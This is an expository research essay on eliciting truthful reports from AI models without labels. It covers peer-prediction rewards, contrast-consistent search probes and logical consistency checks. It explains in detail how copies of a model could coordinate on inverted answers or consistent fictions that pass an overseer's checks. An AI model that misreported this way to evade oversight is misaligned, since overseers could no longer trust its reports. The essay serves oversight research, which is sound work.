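*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that better design cannot remove the exception for relabelling. The result covers every reward that an overseer could calculate from the reports without knowing the prior, which is the probability of each combination of private signals. It holds however complicated the formula is, and even if the reports include predictions as well as answers.

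A yes/no example contains the whole argument. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time and consider two worlds.

- In the mostly-yes world, 70% of the true answers are yes.
- In the mostly-no world, 30% of the true answers are yes.

If the models are honest in the mostly-yes world, both say yes on 46% of questions, both say no on 22%, and they differ on 32%. If they invert their answers in the mostly-no world, the percentages are the same, because that world swaps the yes and no signals and the inversion swaps them back.

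The models' incentives are also the same in both cases. When an honest model in the mostly-yes world is about to report yes, the probability that its peer will report yes is 74%. The probability is the same for an inverting model in the mostly-no world that is about to report yes because its private signal is no. Any given report therefore has the same expected reward for both models, so if honesty is an equilibrium in the mostly-yes world, inversion is an equilibrium in the mostly-no world.

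Let a be the average reward for honesty in the mostly-yes world. It is also the average reward for inversion in the mostly-no world, since the reports are the same. Let b be the average reward for honesty in the mostly-no world, which is likewise the average reward for inversion in the mostly-yes world. Honesty earns a strictly higher average reward than inversion in the mostly-yes world only if a is greater than b, and in the mostly-no world only if b is greater than a. Both conditions can't hold, so no reward can make honesty strictly better in both worlds.

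With more than two answers, the proof repeats this step until the relabelling returns to its starting point. Suppose honesty always earned a strictly higher reward than a relabelling that changes A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Relabelling in the original world earns the same reward as honesty in a world with relabelled signals, so honesty would earn more in the original world than in the relabelled one. By the same argument, honesty would earn more in the relabelled world than in a world with signals relabelled twice. After four steps the signals have their original names again, so honesty in the original world would have to earn more than it does, which is impossible.

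Kong and Schoenebeck's result also applies to stability: a reward that makes honesty a strict equilibrium for every prior in the usual class does the same for each shared relabelling. For example, if two models are both inverting their reports under Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward and one becomes honest while the other continues to invert, the honest model's reward falls from 0.18 to −0.18.

The proof does allow rewards that favour honesty in some worlds. An overseer could give every reporter a small bonus whenever some other reporter says yes. No reporter can affect its own bonus, so individual incentives stay the same, but honesty now earns a higher reward than inversion in the mostly-yes world and a lower one in the mostly-no world. Such a reward helps an overseer who knows which world is actual, but does harm if the overseer has guessed wrong.

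Even full knowledge of the prior doesn't help in the running example. Half of the true answers are yes, and the models are equally reliable whether the true answer is yes or no, so relabelling the signals doesn't change the prior. The values a and b are therefore equal under every possible reward.

### The most that a reward can achieve

Kong and Schoenebeck call an equilibrium focal if it pays strictly more than all others. Honesty cannot always be focal, so they define a weaker goal, calling honesty quasi-focal if it pays the same as its shared relabellings and more than every other equilibrium.

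Their Disagreement Mechanism comes close to this goal. Each reporter gives an answer and a prediction of the other reporters' answers. Two reporters who give the same answer should have had the same signal and so make the same prediction, while two who give different answers should make different predictions. The mechanism pays the whole group more when reporters with different answers make different predictions, and less when reporters with the same answer do.

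Part of the reward depends on the difference between two models' predictions p and q, measured by adding up (√p − √q)² over the possible answers. In the running example, honest models that answer yes predict 68% yes, and those that answer no predict 32%, so the difference is 0.134. Two models give different answers 32% of the time, so this part of the reward averages 0.043. If everyone says yes and predicts that everyone else will, it is zero. If everyone inverts, it averages 0.043 again.

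A reward for disagreement could tempt reporters to disagree on purpose. The mechanism avoids this by basing each reporter's share of the group payment on two other reporters. The part of the payment a reporter can influence rewards accurate predictions and consistency with peers who gave the same answer. Reporters who know each other's strategies use that knowledge to predict better, which brings their predictions closer together and reduces the group payment.

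The protection is complete only for equilibria in which everyone follows the same rule. Kong and Schoenebeck describe an exception for a group with exactly as many reporters as there are possible answers. Each reporter has their own answer, always gives it, and predicts that nobody else will. Their predictions are then further apart than honest ones, although no report depends on a signal. The possible gain from such arrangements shrinks towards zero as the group grows, but relabelling pays as much as honesty in a group of any size.

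### Forecasts from two sources

*Water from Two Rocks* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) extends the analysis from answers to probability forecasts, and from paying people to training predictors. In its example, two predictors forecast whether a startup will succeed. One sees facts about the company and the other sees a survey of amateur investors. The aim is to train both without knowing which past companies succeeded.

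Because plain agreement would reward constant forecasts, Kong and Schoenebeck reward agreement about the same company and penalize agreement about different companies. They measure the agreement between forecasts p₁ and p₂ with

Σ p₁(y)p₂(y)/p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y and p(y) is the overall frequency of each outcome. If the two sources are independent given the true outcome, two correct Bayesian forecasts give exactly the ratio between how often the pair of signals occurs and how often it would occur by chance. This is the ratio inside the formula for mutual information.

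In the running example, two models that both think yes has an 80% chance get (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2)/0.5 = 1.36. If both invert their forecasts and report a 20% chance of yes, the two products in the sum swap, so the result is still 1.36. Kong and Schoenebeck write that without side information, nobody can distinguish honest forecasters from those who share a relabelling. In this paper they call a reward focal if honesty beats everything except such relabellings, which is close to what they called quasi-focal in 2016.

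The theorem guarantees that training to the maximum reward recovers the true outcomes, up to a relabelling, only when the two sources are rich enough that just one hidden variable, apart from its relabellings, explains the connection between them. Two models that see only a yes or no do not meet this condition. Suppose the first model claims to be 100% sure of every answer, and the second claims to be only 68% sure. The formula gives (1 × 0.68)/0.5 = 1.36 when they agree and 0.64 when they differ. Two honest models that are each 80% sure get the same values. The reward therefore cannot be used to distinguish a case where both models are right 80% of the time from one where the first is always right and the second is right 68% of the time.

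If the independence assumption is violated, the maximum reward may not even identify the right variable, let alone its labels. For example, if both sources contain the sex of the company's chief executive, the reward rises when both predictors use it, even if it has nothing to do with success.

### A lie or another language

Kong and Schoenebeck describe a shared relabelling as reporters renaming the signals and then telling the truth. On that description, two models that both say "no" for "yes" and "yes" for "no" are reporting truthfully with the labels swapped.

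The philosopher David Lewis gave a precise account of how such languages work in *Convention* (1969). In his signalling games, a sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both do well if the action suits the state. One of his examples is the sexton who hung one lantern in a Boston church if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well if Paul Revere had also used it. A signal gets its meaning from how senders regularly use it and receivers regularly respond to it.

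Two inverting models fit this account between themselves. Each model's "no" is reliable evidence that its signal was "yes", and the reward depends on how the two sets of reports compare, regardless of what the words mean to anyone else. Inversion would do no harm if the overseer also followed the convention and read every "no" as "yes".

But the overseer reads every "no" as no. Lewis's receiver shares in the success or failure of the resulting action, so a sender who cares about the payoff has a reason to use the code the receiver follows. Peer prediction removes that reason, because the models' reward depends only on their reports and not on how well the overseer acts. An overseer could restore it by rewarding the models according to how well its actions turned out, but that would require finding out the correct answers to at least some questions.

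Whether a relabelled report is a lie in the moral sense depends on the reporter's intent, which the mathematics does not model. The problem for the overseer is that the reports are incorrect in the language it uses to read them.

### Would reporters coordinate on a relabelling?

Most designers of these rewards consider relabelling a theoretical exception. Kong and Schoenebeck call such equilibria "unnatural and risky" because they require extreme coordination. Shnayder and colleagues add that relabelling has no benefit over honesty. It also saves no effort, according to the 2023 paper on three reporters, since people have to form an honest opinion before they can invert it.

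For people answering a survey, this is a good defence. If a person believes that a peer will invert with probability q, honesty earns an average reward of 0.18 × (1 − 2q) under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme. Inversion earns the negative of that, so it is worthwhile only if q is above one half. Someone who thinks that 5% of peers invert expects 0.162 from honesty and −0.162 from inversion. With four possible answers, people coordinating a lie would also have to agree on one of 23 false relabellings.

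People do coordinate when it is easy and pays well. In a 2014 online experiment by Gao and colleagues, participants in a peer-prediction game settled on the highest-paying reports instead of telling the truth. Faltings and colleagues found no such problem in a study from the same year, and Shnayder and colleagues suggest that its larger number of possible answers made coordination harder. Both studies concern answers that carry no information. Inverting every answer is harder to agree on than always giving the same one, and it pays no more than telling the truth.

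The defence has two weaknesses even for people. First, it applies only to rewards that penalize a lone relabeller. Under mutual information or the determinant reward, a person can invert every answer without telling anyone and lose nothing. Second, it assumes that reporters care only about the payment. Shnayder and colleagues state this assumption and note that it excludes a restaurant reviewer who wants to send customers to a particular restaurant. If honesty and a shared relabelling pay exactly the same, even a small interest in the outcome beyond the payment can determine which one reporters choose.

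Copies of one language model can coordinate much more easily than strangers because they have the same weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A rule that one copy has learned is normally available to all of them, so they do not need to communicate or agree on it. If training makes the model invert its answers, both the reporter and the peer will invert theirs. In the calculation for survey respondents, q was the chance that a stranger would happen to invert. For a copy of an inverting model, q is close to 1, and inverting then receives a reward of 0.18, the same as honesty does between honest copies.

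The copies' answers do not have to match perfectly, but mismatches can lower the reward. Developers may give the copies different instructions, and random sampling can lead them to different answers, so a rule that depends on small details of the prompt could produce mismatches. A simple rule, such as inverting every answer on one topic, would be easier to apply consistently despite these differences.

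Training separate models together on a shared reward can make their rules agree, even if they start with different ones. Each model gets a higher reward when its reports fit the other's, so training adjusts each to the other's current behaviour. Neither model has to represent the fact that a convention exists. Lewis's account likewise requires no explicit agreement, since people can follow a convention simply because everyone else does.

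Low risk does not make inversion likely. The reward gives honest copies no reason to start inverting, and a model trained on human text already tends to use yes to mean yes. That habit is a reason to expect honest reports at first, but it comes from pretraining, and the reward does not protect it. If another part of training has already made the copies invert, a reward such as Dasgupta and Ghosh's makes honesty the risky choice, because the first truthful answers will disagree with all the others.

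## Which lies pass logical consistency checks

Rewards that compare two reporters score a shared relabelling as highly as the truth. A logical-consistency reward needs only one reporter, because the overseer can use logic to check its answers against each other. The simplest check is whether a statement and its negation get opposite answers, which a model that inverts every answer will pass. Checks that use "and" and "or" can detect that model, but no logical check can detect a model that consistently describes a world other than the real one.

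### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method built on the negation check, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text, instead of its answers. They hoped CCS would find what a model represents as true even when its output is false. If it did, an overseer could read the private signal directly, and a relabelled report would do no harm.

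For each question, Burns and colleagues wrote one text for each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts, to remove the effect of the word itself. They then trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. This number is supposed to be the probability that the text is true.

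Call the probe's number a for the "Yes" text and b for the "No" text. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

(a + b − 1)² + min(a, b)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the loss includes a second term that is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. After training, the probe's answer is yes if a is larger than b. The loss is calculated without correct answers, so a low loss is a label-free reward for consistency.

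Inverting the probe replaces a with 1 − a and b with 1 − b. The sum inside the first term changes from a + b − 1 to 1 − a − b, which has the same square. The second term can change, because it measures closeness to zero but not closeness to one. For example, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The inverted numbers, 0.1 and 0.8, give 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so the original loss is lower for the inverted answer here.

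Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, saw no reason for this bias and removed it by using the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b in the second term. With this symmetrized loss, both versions in the example score 0.02, and inversion never changes the loss. Reversing the sign of every weight in a linear probe inverts its answers, so each probe has a counterpart with the same loss and the opposite answers. Under the original loss, exchanging a and b also reverses the answer without changing either term.

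Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the loss does not determine which answers mean yes. They scored the probe's answers both ways on each test set and kept the higher accuracy. The probe's accuracy, averaged over ten datasets and five models, was 71.2%. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment that made half of their answers yes, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. The averages leave out a sixth model, T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

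Scoring a probe's answers both as given and reversed, then keeping the better score, makes little difference if the probe is guessing. On a test set of 400 questions, coin tosses would average about 52% instead of 50%. It makes a large difference if the probe mostly separates the "yes" questions from the "no" questions but labels them backwards, because 28.8% correct then becomes 71.2%. The published figure therefore measures how informative the probe's answers were. Deciding whether to reverse them took one more bit of information for each test set, and that bit came from the correct answers. Direct questioning did not need it, because the models already used "yes" to mean yes.

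The method seemed to find information that the models' outputs lacked. In one test, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, putting correct answers there had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual text may have disrupted UnifiedQA's outputs without making it imitate falsehoods.

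### Any yes/no feature can satisfy the loss

Inversion is only one way to preserve the loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any rule for assigning yes or no to questions can reach a loss of zero. For example, the rule could be to answer yes when the question contains an even number of letters. A probe could give a = 1 and b = 0 for those questions and a = 0 and b = 1 for all others. The two numbers always add up to one and one is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero.

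Their second theorem applies to any probe, even an imperfect one, and any set of target answers. Inverting both numbers on exactly the questions where the probe's answer differs from the target makes the probe give the target answers and leaves the symmetrized loss unchanged on every question. This is the consistency version of the coordinated lies that differ from question to question. Each question's loss depends only on its own pair of texts, so 100 questions again allow 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers with the same loss.

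The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but a linear probe may be unable to compute some of them, and training may not find others. Still, using only linear probes offers little protection when the dataset is small. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) points out that a training set can easily contain fewer examples than the activations have coordinates. If the activations for a few hundred questions point in sufficiently different directions, a linear probe with thousands of weights can fit any pattern of answers that includes both yes and no, and can bring the loss as close to zero as training allows.

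With more questions, a linear probe has to use a pattern that holds across the whole dataset. Truth may be one such pattern, but so may anything else the model represents prominently.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the task of classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the end of the rest, then trained 50 probes on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. They classified the reviews well without the added words, but with them, their accuracy on this task fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes separated Banana from Shed with 100% accuracy.

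The result is surprising at first, because both texts in a pair end with the same added word, and CCS looks for differences within pairs. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, attribute it to how a model can represent combinations of features. Suppose that, along one direction in the activations, the "positive" text scores 3 higher than the "negative" text when both end in Banana, and 1 higher when both end in Shed. The average difference is 2, and subtracting the averages removes it. This leaves +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed, which looks exactly like a yes/no answer to each question.

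In a second experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review. Her opinion was positive or negative at random, so it carried no information about the review. The probes predicted her opinion accurately but failed to classify the reviews. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected whether the label at the end of the text repeated the word Alice had used, rather than her opinion itself.

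Both failures are worse than a systematic lie, because a probe's report of Banana or Shed gives no information about the reviews. Its mutual information with an honest peer would be zero. The consistency loss does not rule out such reports, because it never compares the answers with other evidence about the reviews.

A third experiment produced something closer to a lie about one topic. The task was to name the subject of short texts, half of which were about companies. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and correct answers about everything else. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, while doing well on all other subjects. The evidence for this result is weaker, because an instruction-trained model in the same study remained accurate and Laurito and colleagues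 could not reproduce the effect with three other models.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction along which data vary most. This method makes no explicit use of logic, but when they applied it to the differences between the two texts in each pair, it gave much the same answers as CCS. They took this as evidence that the consistency condition contributes little.

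That inference is less clear than it seems. The research group EleutherAI, in a 2024 report on a related method called VINC-S, pointed out that

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where A and B are the values of the two texts along some direction. The variance of the difference is larger when A tends to be high where B is low, so principal component analysis rewards negation consistency too. But the same formula also rewards any direction with a large spread, whatever it represents.

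### Where the method stands

Later researchers fixed particular distractions without solving the general problem. Laurito and colleagues grouped the pairs by their average activations, which separated the Banana texts from the Shed texts, and then subtracted averages within each group. In the random-word experiment with the Mistral-7B model, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77%. They write that their method does not distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it is simulating, such as Alice's.

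EleutherAI added a requirement that paraphrases of a statement get similar scores. The team tested probes on models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and used labelled examples to decide which end of the scale meant true. It measured success by AUROC, the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. The best settings gave no weight to negation consistency and reached 0.648, averaged over all layers of the models. Equal weights on variance and negation consistency gave 0.611. EleutherAI described the project's experiments as largely unsuccessful.

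The confidence term is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) trained probes on two parts of UnifiedQA. The more confident probe was right on 52.3% of the questions in one dataset, while the less confident one was right on 97.8%. They recommend that researchers stop treating the probes' outputs as probabilities. Several other losses performed about as well as CCS on the same pairs of texts, so they credit the pairs more than the loss for the method's successes.

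Schouten and Bloem found that the result depends heavily on the dataset. With one Llama model, the average accuracy of CCS ranged from 100% on comparisons of numbers to about chance on COPA, a dataset where the task is to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event. They changed the search to return a ranked list of directions instead of one. On COPA, the top direction separated good events from bad ones, and the second predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy. An overseer can use the rankings to see that a dataset contains more than one consistent feature, but not to tell which feature is truth. Schouten and Bloem worked that out by looking at examples and correct answers.

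Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use CCS to measure whether models separate harmful statements from safe ones. Their contradiction index is high if a probe accepts both a statement and its opposite, or rejects both. A probe that gives 0.92 to the safe statement and 0.14 to the harmful one scores

0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 ≈ 0.20.

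If the probe inverts both numbers, the two products swap and the index stays at 0.20. Sadiekh and colleagues recognize that a pattern can be internally consistent but favour the harmful statements.

Newer methods have also been more accurate than CCS. Wen and colleagues tested CCS using the best layer and the better of its two readings. It scored 67% on mathematics problems, 63% on common misconceptions and 53% on judging which answer is more helpful. Their own method, based on mutual predictability, scored 77%, 90.9% and 68% on the same tasks.

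Canavan and colleagues found that distractions affect a much wider range of methods. They used a dataset of public statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning more closely, even those of a probe trained on correct answers to an easier task. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

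Recent work mostly uses CCS as a baseline for other methods and as a tool for studying activations. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements generated by language models, still includes it. The benchmark's version trains the probe without labels, then uses labelled examples only to decide whether to flip the score.

### Catching inversion with "and" and "or"

Burns and colleagues suggested a way to make that decision without labels, using statements that combine two others. Let p be "copper conducts electricity", which is true, and let q be "spiders have six legs", which is false. The table gives the true answers, the same answers inverted, and the answers that would be true if p were false and q were true.

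| Statement | True answers | Every answer inverted | True answers in the other world |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | True | False | False |
| q | False | True | True |
| not p | False | True | True |
| not q | True | False | False |
| p and q | False | True | False |
| p or q | True | False | True |

The inverted answers pass the negation check, because a statement and its negation still get opposite answers. They fail the conjunction check when p is true and q is false, because the model calls "p and q" true but p false, and "p and q" can be true only if both parts are. They also fail the check for "or" in this case, because the model calls q true but "p or q" false.

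The conjunction test detects inversion only if the two parts have different answers. If p and q are both true, then "p and q" is true, and a model that inverts all three answers calls all three false, which is consistent. In the running example, each model says yes to about half of the questions, so about half of all pairs have different answers. A model that inverted every answer, including those to combined questions, would contradict itself on those pairs. An honest model that worked out combined answers from its own signals would never contradict itself, even where its signals were wrong, so the test penalizes inversion but not honest mistakes.

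The same test applies to degrees of belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) notes that an overseer can test whether claims are coherent without knowing whether any of them is true, and that theories of belief generally require probabilities to obey the standard axioms. Suppose a model gives p a probability of 0.8, q a probability of 0.3 and "p and q" a probability of 0.2. Inverting these values gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, which makes "p and q" more probable than either p or q alone, and the axioms rule that out.

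Some other rules of probability still hold after the inversion. For example, P(p and q) + P(p or q) must equal P(p) + P(q). With the original values, P(p or q) is 0.9 and both sides equal 1.1. After inversion, both sides equal 0.9. Adding equations to the reward helps only if they treat true and false differently.

Appendix A of Burns and colleagues' paper applies the idea to the two groups into which CCS sorts statements. Of any two statements drawn from different groups, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" a true one. The group in which the probe puts the "and" statement is therefore the false group. Burns and colleagues proposed this as possible in principle, but in their experiments they used the correct answers to choose the more accurate way of labeling the groups.

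The procedure assumes that the probe works on both simple and combined statements, which may not be true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports on probes that were trained on simple affirmative statements and then applied to statements containing "not". In layers 4 to 10, the probes ranked affirmative statements almost perfectly but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A similar reversal on statements containing "and" would make the overseer choose the wrong group with complete confidence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, in which case an overseer would have to check each model separately.

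The conjunction test also depends on a shared meaning for "and". If "and" meant "or", and "or" meant "and", every answer in the inverted column would follow the ordinary rules for combining statements. For example, the model calls p false and q true, so it should call "p and q" true if "and" means that at least one part is true. Inverting all answers and swapping these two words therefore produces a consistent language. The overseer can tell the inverted answers from honest ones by knowing that the model uses "and" in the usual sense.

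That knowledge ties a model's answers to the truth at only a few points, but a language model's pretraining gives good reason to rely on it. It works because logic alone determines the correct answers to some questions. "Copper conducts electricity or it does not" is true whatever copper does, so calling it false reveals that the model has inverted its answers. But a model could answer all such questions correctly and still misreport everything that logic alone does not settle.

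### One right answer among several

Inversion can also fail a consistency check on multiple-choice questions. Suppose exactly one of k options is right, and the model judges each option separately. An honest model calls one option true and k − 1 false, while an inverting model calls k − 1 true and one false. These patterns match only if k is 2. With three or more options, the inverting model claims that at least two mutually exclusive answers are right.

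The same is true of probabilities. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, they add up to 1. The inverted values are 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which add up to 3. In general, inverted probabilities for k options add up to k − 1.

The check cannot detect a model that consistently swaps the option labels. For example, a model could report B when its signal is A, C when it is B, D when it is C, and A when it is D. It would still call exactly one option true on every question. All 24 relabellings of four options pass, including the truthful one that leaves every option in place. Nine of them move every option, so a model with perfectly accurate signals that used one of these would get every question wrong.

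The check covers each question separately, so using a different relabelling for each one doesn't affect the result. For 100 questions with four options each, 4¹⁰⁰ sets of answers pass, or about 10⁶⁰. The check rejects every answer that names no option or several options, but accepts any answer that names a single wrong option.

### Consistent fictions

When A is the right answer, a model can lie by giving the answers that would be true if B were right. The last column of the table with copper and spiders is another example. Its answers to p and q are both false, but all its other answers follow from them, so the column passes every check that the inverted column fails.

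The argument applies to every logical check, however elaborate. The overseer does not know the facts, so a fair check must accept true answers whatever the facts turn out to be. For every world the overseer considers possible, the check must therefore accept the answers that would be true in that world. A model can pass by picking any one of these worlds and answering as if it were the real one.

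For n independent facts there are 2ⁿ possible worlds, one of which is real. 100 such facts, their negations, and every combination of two facts with "and" or "or" make 10,100 statements. The negation check alone leaves 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, because it does not restrict the combined statements. Adding the rules for "and" and "or" reduces this to 2¹⁰⁰, one set for each world. Further logical questions about the same facts cannot reduce this number.

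Consistency checks can rule out more sets of answers when the facts constrain one another. Suppose a model answers yes or no to whether one person is taller than another, for every pair in a group of ten people with different heights. There are 45 questions and about 35 trillion ways to answer them. If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, A must be taller than C. Applying this rule throughout leaves only 3,628,800 sets of answers, one for each possible order of the ten people. One of these orders is the reverse of the true order, so a model that inverts all 45 comparisons is consistent but wrong about every pair.

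The links between facts make lying more work. An honest model is consistent without extra work to the extent that its beliefs are accurate, because the real world does not contradict itself. A model that lies has to adjust its other answers to fit each lie. If a company's revenue is 10, its costs are 7 and its profit is 3, a model that reports revenue of 12 must also raise the costs or the profit by 2. The new figure may then conflict with tax records or the number of employees. A model with limited ability, or one that answers each question without access to its other answers, could easily contradict itself. Consistency checks are therefore more useful for densely connected facts than for unrelated ones, and more useful against a careless liar than a capable one.

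Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more elaborate consistency checks would be enough to isolate what a model itself knows. To predict text from the internet, a model must represent the beliefs of many people, including political groups, followers of superstitions and famous individuals. These beliefs are consistent in many of the ways that knowledge is, so a search for consistency could find any of them. Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to contain many such truth-like features. Burns had suggested in a 2022 essay that there would be only a few, and that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own.

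People's beliefs are rarely consistent in every detail, so a demanding enough check might still separate some of them from knowledge. There is little evidence on this so far, because the Banana and Alice experiments used only negation, and Canavan and colleagues list more sophisticated consistency properties among the approaches they did not test. Even a check that separated all such beliefs from knowledge would still pass consistent fictions, because they contain no contradictions.

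### The coherence theory of truth

Philosophers have argued about this problem for more than a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines a coherence theory as one that holds that the truth of a proposition consists in its coherence with some specified set of propositions. The main rival, the correspondence theory, holds that truth consists in a relation to the world. Many early defenders of coherence were idealists, who thought of reality as something like a collection of beliefs. According to the same entry, a belief on that view cannot be true by matching something that is not a belief, so only its relations to other beliefs can make it true.

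The first of Bertrand Russell's two objections to the coherence theory of truth in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912, available from Standard Ebooks) is that there may be more than one coherent body of beliefs. An imaginative novelist could invent a past for the world that fits everything people now know but differs from what happened. Russell's best-known example, from another work, is the claim that Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder. Stubbs was not hanged, but the claim would cohere with a sufficiently large set of other false claims. The Philosophers' Magazine calls this the standard objection to the theory.

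Russell's second objection is that coherence presupposes the laws of logic. Two claims are incoherent if they cannot both be true, and we can only know this if we already accept that contradictions are false. Coherence cannot establish that principle, because without it no two claims would be incoherent. The conjunction test has a similar limit, since it relies on the ordinary meaning of "and" and cannot establish that meaning from the answers alone.

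Some idealists would have rejected the first objection. In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell describes a version of their view, defended by Harold Joachim in 1906, according to which any set of propositions short of the whole truth is inconsistent. If Joachim was right, every false statement would contradict itself once someone traced its implications far enough, and a sufficiently thorough consistency check would catch every lie. The laws of physics connect the conductivity of copper to many other facts, but a reporter could misstate those laws too, and logic alone does not rule out a world with different laws.

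*Truth and Knowledge* (2021) gives a more modest reply, that Russell's objection confuses coherence with consistency. It argues that if a statement and its negation are both consistent with a theory, this shows only that consistency is the wrong interpretation of coherence. It also says that a claim has to cohere with "Everything". The novelist's past fits a selected set of beliefs, but it might not fit every document, memory and physical trace that exists. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, go further and argue that Russell invented the theory he attacked. They also believe that none of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held it, though their paper does not argue for this broader claim.

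The modest reply may rescue a theory of truth, but it helps an overseer only if the background set includes something the reporter does not control. A consistent fiction coheres perfectly with a set made up only of the reporter's own answers. Adding the overseer's observations rules out any fiction that conflicts with them, but the overseer is then relying on facts from a source other than the reporter.

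Russell accepted that coherence is often an important test of truth once some truths are known. How much it helps depends on how closely the facts are connected. If a model ranks ten people by height either correctly or in exactly reverse order, an overseer who independently checks one pair can tell whether all 45 pairwise comparisons are right. With 100 unrelated true-or-false questions, knowing ten answers still leaves 2⁹⁰ consistent ways to answer the other 90, so a model could be right about those ten and wrong about everything else.

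## How the starting point decides between truth and consistent error

Agreement rewards and consistency checks both give many different sets of answers the same top score. The starting point largely determines which of these sets training settles on.

### Two models learning to agree

Take the two models from the running example, whose private signals are each right 80% of the time. On each question, the first model reports its signal honestly with probability t₁ and inverts it otherwise. The second does the same with probability t₂. They agree on 68% of questions if both are honest or both invert, and on 32% if only one inverts, so their expected agreement is

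1/2 + 0.18(2t₁ − 1)(2t₂ − 1).

The factor 2t − 1 is 1 for a model that is always honest, 0 for one that inverts half its answers at random, and −1 for one that always inverts. Honesty earns the first model 0.36(2t₂ − 1) more reward than inversion, where t₂ is the probability that the second model answers honestly. Honesty therefore earns more if t₂ is above one half, and inversion earns more if it is below.

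Suppose each round of training multiplies a model's odds of being honest by e raised to ten times that advantage, where the ten sets the speed of training. The table shows what happens when both models start at 0.6 and when both start at 0.4.

| Round | Honest reports, starting at 0.6 | Correct reports | Honest reports, starting at 0.4 | Correct reports | Agreement in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
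| 0 | 60% | 56% | 40% | 44% | 50.7% |
| 1 | 75.5% | 65.3% | 24.5% | 34.7% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 95.1% | 77.0% | 4.9% | 23.0% | 64.6% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 79.9% | 0.2% | 20.1% | 67.9% |

The overseer sees only the last column, which rises in the same way whether the models are becoming more honest or less.

Both end states are stable because a small departure by one model lowers agreement, so training reverses the departure. Gold labels can move the models out of joint inversion only if they carry enough weight in the reward to offset the lost agreement. At exactly one half, neither behaviour earns a higher reward on average. But a real training run estimates the reward from a limited sample, so chance soon moves the models to one side, and the reward then pushes them further in that direction.

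If the models start on opposite sides of one half, both end up on the side of the model that started further from it. Starting values of 0.7 and 0.4 lead to two honest models, while 0.7 and 0.2 lead to two inverting ones. A reward based on the squared determinant instead rises as either model moves away from one half in either direction, so starting values of 0.7 and 0.4 would produce one honest model and one that always inverts.

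The calculation assumes that each model picks the answers to invert at random. If copies of one model all invert the same answers, an agreement reward does not push them toward either truth or error.

### Training a model on its own majority answer

A single language model can be trained in a similar way on its own answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model answers each unlabelled question many times, often 64. The most common final answer is treated as the correct one, and training raises the probability of the responses that gave that answer.

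Suppose 45% of the samples give the same wrong answer, 40% give the right answer, and the rest are scattered. If each update doubles the odds of the majority answer, three updates raise the wrong answer's share to 87% and cut the right answer's to 10%. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if the same answer stays in the lead and every update increases its share. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove a similar result for the answer the model is most likely to give at the start. Both results hold whether or not the answer is right.

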